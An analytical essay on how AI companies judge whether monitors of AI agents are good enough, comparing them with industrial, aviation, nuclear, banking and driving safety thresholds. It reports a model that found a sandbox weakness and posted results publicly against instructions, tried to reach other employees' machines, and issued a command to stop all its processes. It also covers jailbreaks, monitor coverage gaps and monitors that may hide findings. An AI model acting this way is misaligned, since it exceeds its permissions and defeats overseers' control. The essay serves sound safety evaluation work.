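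Supervisors still use value at risk to test whether a bank's model is accurate, because they can easily count the days on which losses exceeded a predicted quantile. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the tail, is harder to check because a year of about 250 trading days has only six in the worst 2.5%. An operator that judges its monitor by expected shortfall would have the same difficulty.

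A bank with a larger expected shortfall can keep its positions if it holds more capital, so expected shortfall also isn't a pass-or-fail threshold. An AI company following the same approach would accept a monitor that performs worse in the worst cases only if the company had more money, backups or other safeguards to absorb the harm.

### Automated driving

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before selling a fully automated vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer defines its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but the manufacturer can use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

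The indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours is an average over all driving. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets this figure from driving alone. The American death rate in 2013 was about 2.7 per 10 million hours, assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour as in Kalra and Paddock's example. The indicative figure is therefore somewhat stricter, although real driving speeds and traffic differ.

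The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to the draft, arguing that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety instead of letting manufacturers set it for their own vehicles. The indicative figure only partly addresses this objection because it isn't binding.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, keeping it in force but changing several definitions, including the one for automated valet parking.

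### Control rooms

The standards so far mostly limit harm or missed harm. Two standards for industrial control rooms instead limit how many alarms an operator receives. EEMUA 191 comes from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation. Their recommended limits for each operator are similar:

| Measure | Recommended limit |
|---|---|
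| Average in normal operation | About 1 alarm every 10 minutes |
| Highest manageable average | About 2 alarms every 10 minutes |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% |

The first two are averages, and the third is a tail measure, included because alarms come in floods. An operator might receive only 100 alarms a day, well within the limit on the average, but get 60 of them in the 10 minutes after a pump fails, when they are busiest.

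One alarm every 10 minutes is 144 a day for a post staffed around the clock. The company in the running example has about 10,000 alarms a day, so it would need about 70 such posts. One post could handle its budget of 100 false alarms. The intensive care beds in San Francisco averaged 187 audible alarms a day each, so a nurse looking after two beds would have exceeded even the higher limit.

These guidelines are based largely on experience, and they count true and false alarms alike. A control room could meet every limit by switching off useful alarms, so the guidelines make sense only alongside a limit on misses. Judging a written record of an AI agent's work may also take much longer than responding to a pressure alarm, in which case 144 a day would be far too many.

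### How the standards compare

| Field | What is measured | Threshold | Who must show it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety | Chance that the safety system fails when needed | From 10% at level 1 to 0.01% at level 4 | Plant operator and suppliers | Average, with a fault-tolerance rule |
| Aviation, all failures | Probability per flight hour | 1 in a billion for a catastrophe | Manufacturer | Average, with a ban on catastrophic single failures |
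| Aviation, hidden failures | Risk once a hidden fault is present, and the chance of that fault | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and 1 in 1,000 | Manufacturer | Limit on specific risk |
| Nuclear, design-basis accidents | Whether the plant survives a listed accident plus one failure | Pass or fail | Reactor designer or operator | Design rule |
| Nuclear, safety goals | Frequency of core damage | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | Operator, with checks by the regulator | Average |
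| Eye-disease screening | Sensitivity and specificity | 85% and 82.5% | Developer | Average |
| Banking | Average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes | Sets the capital required | Bank | Tail measure |
| Automated driving | Deaths per hour of operation | 1 in 10 million, not binding | Manufacturer | Average |
| Control rooms | Alarms per operator | About 1 every 10 minutes, with floods under 1% of the time | Plant operator | Average and tail measure |

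The common claim is partly right about the engineering, because most of these fields give special attention to the failures that do the most damage. But none of them requires a detector to perform well on its hardest case, so the claim is wrong about the numerical thresholds.

### Where the numbers stop working for AI monitors

Engineers can multiply the chance of a hidden fault by the chance of a second failure because the two are independent. Similarly, if the company's monitor is down 0.1% of the time, it will be down for about one in 1,000 accidental harms. But an attacker who can see that the monitor is down can act at that moment, and then the low downtime offers almost no protection. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that its safety assessments cover, so the one in a billion figure does not apply to deliberate attacks.

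The industrial thresholds are also meant for systems that rarely have to act. The lower bands in IEC 61508 suit a system that acts once a year or less, whereas the company has 3,650 harmful sessions a year. If any miss could cause a catastrophe and the company would tolerate one in 10,000 years, the monitor could miss only about one harmful session in 36 million. That rate is 365 times lower than the lowest in level 4, and demonstrating it would take about 110 million harmful cases without a miss. No monitor could realistically meet such a threshold alone, so the company would have to reduce the number of harmful sessions or the damage that one miss can do.

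For systems with more than one demand a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. According to *Concepts and Requirements*, level 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, the company's monitor has one every 48 hours, about 2,000 times the limit. Most of the misses may do little harm, so the comparison is harsh, but it shows how far an ordinary AI monitor is from the lowest industrial level.

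Some industrial measures would give misleading scores if applied to monitors. The safe failure fraction, for example, counts a spurious shutdown as a safe failure because it leaves the plant in a safe state. The company's monitor averages 10,000 false alarms and half a miss a day. If the false alarms count as safe failures, its fraction is 99.995%, which falls in the best category. Raising more false alarms would improve the score but would exhaust the reviewers.

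Thresholds are also hard to set when the harm is poorly understood. An aircraft manufacturer has to know what a failure would do before it can look up the permitted probability, and decades of crashes and investigations help it judge that. Nobody has a comparable record for, for example, an AI agent that slowly weakens a company's security over months. The company might put such harm in the wrong class or leave it out, and then its threshold would be wrong however precisely it was calculated.

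### Whether design rules transfer better

One reply is that AI companies should borrow the design rules but not the numerical thresholds. Aviation regulators do this when they can't calculate a probability. The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from its probability limits because numerical estimates are not practical. Instead, the manufacturer has to assume a jam at any position the control normally reaches and show that the aircraft can still fly and land. The only general exception is for jams just before touchdown, if the manufacturer has minimised the risk of one.

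The company could apply the same reasoning to misses. It would assume that the monitor misses a harmful session and ask what the agent could then do. If the agent could destroy the only copy of its customers' records, one miss would be catastrophic, and the company would have to add a backup that the agent can't reach. This approach works against attackers as well as accidents, and it doesn't require knowing the miss rate.

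Several other aviation rules would carry over in the same way. The system should signal when its monitor has stopped working. Automatic checks should keep hidden faults from lasting long. Two safeguards should count as one unless someone can show that they fail independently. Under that last rule, two language models with similar training would probably count as a single monitor, because such models often make the same mistakes.

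But design rules protect only against failures that somebody anticipated, as Three Mile Island showed. A company that had never considered that its security might slowly weaken would neither design against this nor test for it.

A requirement that no single miss by a monitor be catastrophic can be impossible to satisfy. A backup makes deleted records recoverable, but no design can recover a secret that an agent has already leaked. The company can withhold the secret from the agent, which removes the risk but may also make the agent much less useful. Otherwise, it must accept that a single miss might be catastrophic and estimate how likely that miss is.

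Regulators sometimes move from fixed requirements towards probabilities. Before 2024, the written rule on thrust reversers required manufacturers to show that an aircraft would stay controllable if one deployed in flight. The 2024 rule lets them show instead that such a deployment is extremely improbable, an approach the FAA had already accepted for many designs. Air Tech Consulting objected, citing three recent incidents. The FAA replied that these were component failures or false warnings and that none involved a reverser deploying in flight. It kept the option, while noting that a reverser had deployed on a FedEx cargo aircraft in June 2023. For that older design, Boeing had shown that the aircraft was controllable in some flight conditions and relied on the reverser's calculated reliability in the rest.

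## How AI developers and regulators accept monitors today

AI has no equivalent of the safety integrity levels used in chemical plants. Developers choose how to test their own monitors and decide whether the results are good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these results. The numerical limits they set beforehand are mostly on false alarms, and they tend to judge detection by comparing a monitor with whatever came before it.

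### OpenAI's alarm counts

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that checks the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK reports that it covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor.

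That is about seven moderate alerts a day, or at most one in 20,000 sessions, so a small team could read them all. But alert counts are weak evidence of how much the monitor misses. Suppose it covered 20 million independent sessions and raised no alerts for the most serious misbehaviour. If it catches 95% of such misbehaviour, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 6 million sessions. If it catches only 10%, the bound is about one in 670,000, and if it catches none, there is no bound.

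OpenAI also compared the monitor's alarms with problems employees had reported separately, and the monitor had flagged all of those problems. This is better evidence because the reports didn't depend on the monitor. If there were 30 reports, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 10% on the monitor's miss rate for similar problems.

However, employees can only report what they notice. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, half of it obvious and half subtle. A monitor that catches all 500 obvious cases and 100 of the subtle ones has a detection rate of 60%. But if employees report 30 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, the monitor will have caught 100% of the reported cases.

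By October 2026 OpenAI had a system with five layers: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews sessions, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, and each of the four automated layers keeps 95% of the real cases it receives, together they would keep 81%.

OpenAI evaluates this system by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having people try to defeat the monitors. The tests can give a detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour. Audits can find misses in real use, although random checks find very few when harm is rare. Trying to defeat the monitors is the best way to find a blind spot, but it doesn't show how often that blind spot occurs in ordinary sessions.

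### Restoring access after an incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a decision to rely on a monitor. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in some ways that tests before deployment had not captured. In one case, a user told the model to post results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website.

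OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines whole sessions, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It concluded that it could restore limited access.

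This was a judgement about worst-case performance. OpenAI accepted a few trivial misses but presumably would not have accepted a single serious one. However, it gave no miss rate and did not state before the test what limit the monitor had to meet.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the low-severity misses, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, for no good reason, the model connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried to connect to some of other employees' machines. Neither did much damage, but someone who rated misses by the damage they could have done might rate both higher.

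OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it restored access several weeks before the post. That is reassuring only to the extent that its monitors would have detected one. The replays also cover failures that OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't always repeat the misbehaviour in them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors that stop a chatbot from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules for what is and isn't allowed, uses a language model to generate examples of both, and trains the classifiers on them. The classifiers block answers without waiting for a reviewer, so a false alarm leaves someone with a harmless question without an answer.

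The main purpose of constitutional classifiers is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that get detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that these attacks are the most dangerous because a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps. Testing for universal jailbreaks is close to measuring worst-group performance. Each attack method is a group, and the tester averages over the questions within each group, then looks for the method that gets the most answers.

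Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but the classifier had flagged the answer, and a software error had then let up to 128 more tokens through.

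The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second one that covered only chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers, and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The evidence on the worst attacks and the evidence on the average therefore came from two different systems. The 3,000 or more hours of human attacks were on the early version, so we can't infer from them how well the second would have held up.

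Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used the method of fixing the false-alarm rate first. They set the thresholds of the classifiers they compared so that each flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Then they paid people to attack them. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight harmful questions:

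| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Classifier that judges answers together with the questions | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version of the same idea | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |

Both newer systems had about half the rate of the old one, but the numbers are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, and each vulnerability were equally likely to turn up on any query, there would still be a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the second. The equivalent chance for the two-stage system is about 11%. Changes to the questions and payments also weaken that comparison.

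These rates measure how hard the first success is, so they aren't miss rates either. Someone who finds a vulnerability after 100,000 queries can use it on every query afterwards. How hard the first success is also depends on who is trying. None of the paid attackers found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

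The final system adds a probe that reads the chatbot's activations and takes little compute. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, so its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. At 0.05%, the company in the running example would have about 500 false alarms a day, compared with 3,800 at 0.38%.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system was the most robust they had tested. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and again no attack got answers to all eight questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. If people find such attacks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,700 hours means the rate is probably below one per 570 hours. A team of ten working full time for two weeks could still have up to a 76% chance of finding one, and a more skilled team could find one sooner.

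### Which limits developers set beforehand

OpenAI's system card for the older GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, also reports a relative result. It says the model's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. If the traffic was similar and all of that activity was harmful, the older safeguards must have missed at least 90% of it. If most of it was harmless, the increase was mainly in false alarms. The tenfold figure alone can't show how much harm still gets through. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards create friction for harmless users, who can retry a request on a less capable model.

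The main results from both companies show the same reliance on comparisons:

| Monitor | Measure and test set | Result | Threshold or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Problems reported by employees that the monitor also flagged | All of them | Employees' reports |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Severity of misses in replayed incidents | All low | Earlier safeguards, with no threshold |
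| Claude Code's classifier, August 2026 | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | 89% | 13.6% for human testers |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | New jailbreak attempts refused in automated tests | Over 95% | 14% without classifiers |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026, intermediate versions | Harmful-answer vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.009 | 0.019 for the previous design, with false alarms set at 0.1% |
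| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026, final version | Conversations flagged on real traffic | 0.05% | 0.38% more refusals in 2025 |

Of the numbers here, only the 0.1% limit on false alarms was set before testing. One likely reason is that false alarms annoy paying users immediately, while a miss may go unnoticed. False-alarm limits are also much easier to test than limits on misses.

Comparisons are useful for choosing between two monitors, but they can't establish whether the better one is good enough to replace another safeguard. A monitor can be twice as good as a very bad one and still be inadequate. Gao's research on activation monitors instead set a requirement of 80% detection in advance and reported that the monitor failed to meet it.

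### Claims that outsiders could test

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants developers to make specific claims that outsiders can check. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and try to verify or falsify its safety claims.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this to the monitors that companies use on their own agents. They propose six claims, starting with coverage, capability and trust.

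The coverage claim is that monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally. In March, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. The same gap would leave the company in the running example with 1,000 unmonitored sessions a day. If harmful sessions were spread evenly, only one in 1,000 would go unmonitored, but an agent trying to avoid the monitor would have good reason to look for the gap. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, spent three weeks examining the coverage and security of OpenAI's monitoring from the inside and found several new weaknesses.

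The capability claim is that the monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment", in which an agent runs within the company but outside its developers' control. Taken literally, this is a worst-case claim, so one undetected attempt would disprove it. Supporting it is much harder, because each realistic attempt could take an expert days to build, and detecting all of 300 varied attempts would show only that the miss rate was probably below 1% on attempts of those kinds.

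The third claim is that the monitors can be trusted. Developers often build them from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the mistakes of the agent it watches. It might also deliberately fail to report something. Ordinary detection tests can't rule this out, because a monitor could do well on all of them and still fail to report a case that mattered.

monika_j and Hobbhahn leave sandboxes and other ways of limiting damage out of these claims. They concentrate on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would disclose it properly. A company that meant to accept a monitor would also need to know what an agent could do before the alarm, or without one.

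Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about its models, including that they never attempted subversion during internal use and that reasoning about subversion would be detected. The first claim is only as strong as the second, because undetected attempts would look the same as no attempts. OpenAI's lack of high-severity alarms is insufficient evidence by itself for the same reason.

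OpenAI has agreed to a trial of embedded evaluations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends going further, with continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. It lists monitoring of internal agents among the three areas that assessments should cover first.

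Continuous assessment suits monitors because both the monitors and the agents they monitor change often. A four-month trial can reveal problems and show which claims are supported by evidence, but its results may be out of date once the next model is released.

### What the EU and the United States ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign must decide in advance how to judge whether each serious risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, such as how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

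They also have to leave a safety margin, which should allow for errors in the assessment and for people getting around the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it.

The Code sets no detection rate or false-alarm rate for monitors. Developers can use tiers based on a model's abilities to determine when they need a monitor, but they still have to decide how good it must be. AI developers write their own criteria, as manufacturers of automated vehicles do in the EU. An outsider can at least ask for the reasoning and object if the safety margin doesn't account for problems such as a monitor's untested blind spots.

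American requirements are less settled. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Standards for accepting safety monitors could require anything from a written monitoring policy to a measured miss rate. An auditor can check either, but a company could meet the policy requirement with a monitor that misses most harmful sessions.

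### Whether to fix numerical thresholds now

The best reason to set thresholds now is that people find it hard to judge results fairly after seeing them. A developer testing a monitor may have a valuable model waiting for release, which can make any miss seem minor or unrealistic. There is no sign that OpenAI lowered its standards when it judged the misses in its replay test, but it had not published an earlier standard that outsiders could check.

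An imperfect threshold can still prevent this. The developers of the eye-disease test in the previous section had to commit to 85% sensitivity before their trial, though nobody could prove that 85% was exactly right. A regulator can also raise a threshold later. And outside evaluators need some number to test a claim like "our monitors would detect this", because no monitor detects everything.

The best reason to wait is that nobody yet knows how to build a standard test. The UK AI Security Institute found in November 2026 that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how testers produced the test cases. For the company in the running example, that range means between about seven and 840 misses a year. Under a 5% limit, the same monitor would pass or fail depending on who built the test, and a developer that could choose its own test would have an incentive to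 choose an easy one.

OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in new ways that its existing tests hadn't captured, so a monitor could have met a strict threshold on those tests and still missed the new failures. Accepting the monitor might then do harm if it led the company to drop human approval or give its agents more access. Showing that a monitor meets a threshold low enough to matter for catastrophic harm also takes more independent test cases than most developers could collect.

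These objections are strong against one official miss rate for every monitor, but much weaker against a developer writing down its own threshold, its test and what it will do if the monitor fails. If outsiders build the test cases, the developer can't pick easy ones.

The company in the running example could do this now. It might limit false alarms to 0.01% and ask outside testers to plant 100 harmful sessions of each of 20 kinds, 2,000 in all. The monitor would have to catch at least 90 of the 100 sessions of each kind, and the company would keep human approval for any kind that failed. A monitor that missed 5% of every kind would have about a 79% chance of passing on all 20. One that missed 20% of a kind would have less than a 1% chance of passing on that kind.

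For harms where a single miss could be disastrous, 100 sessions are far too few, and even a pass would leave a lot of uncertainty. The company would have to keep its backups and access limits for those harms whatever the monitor scored.
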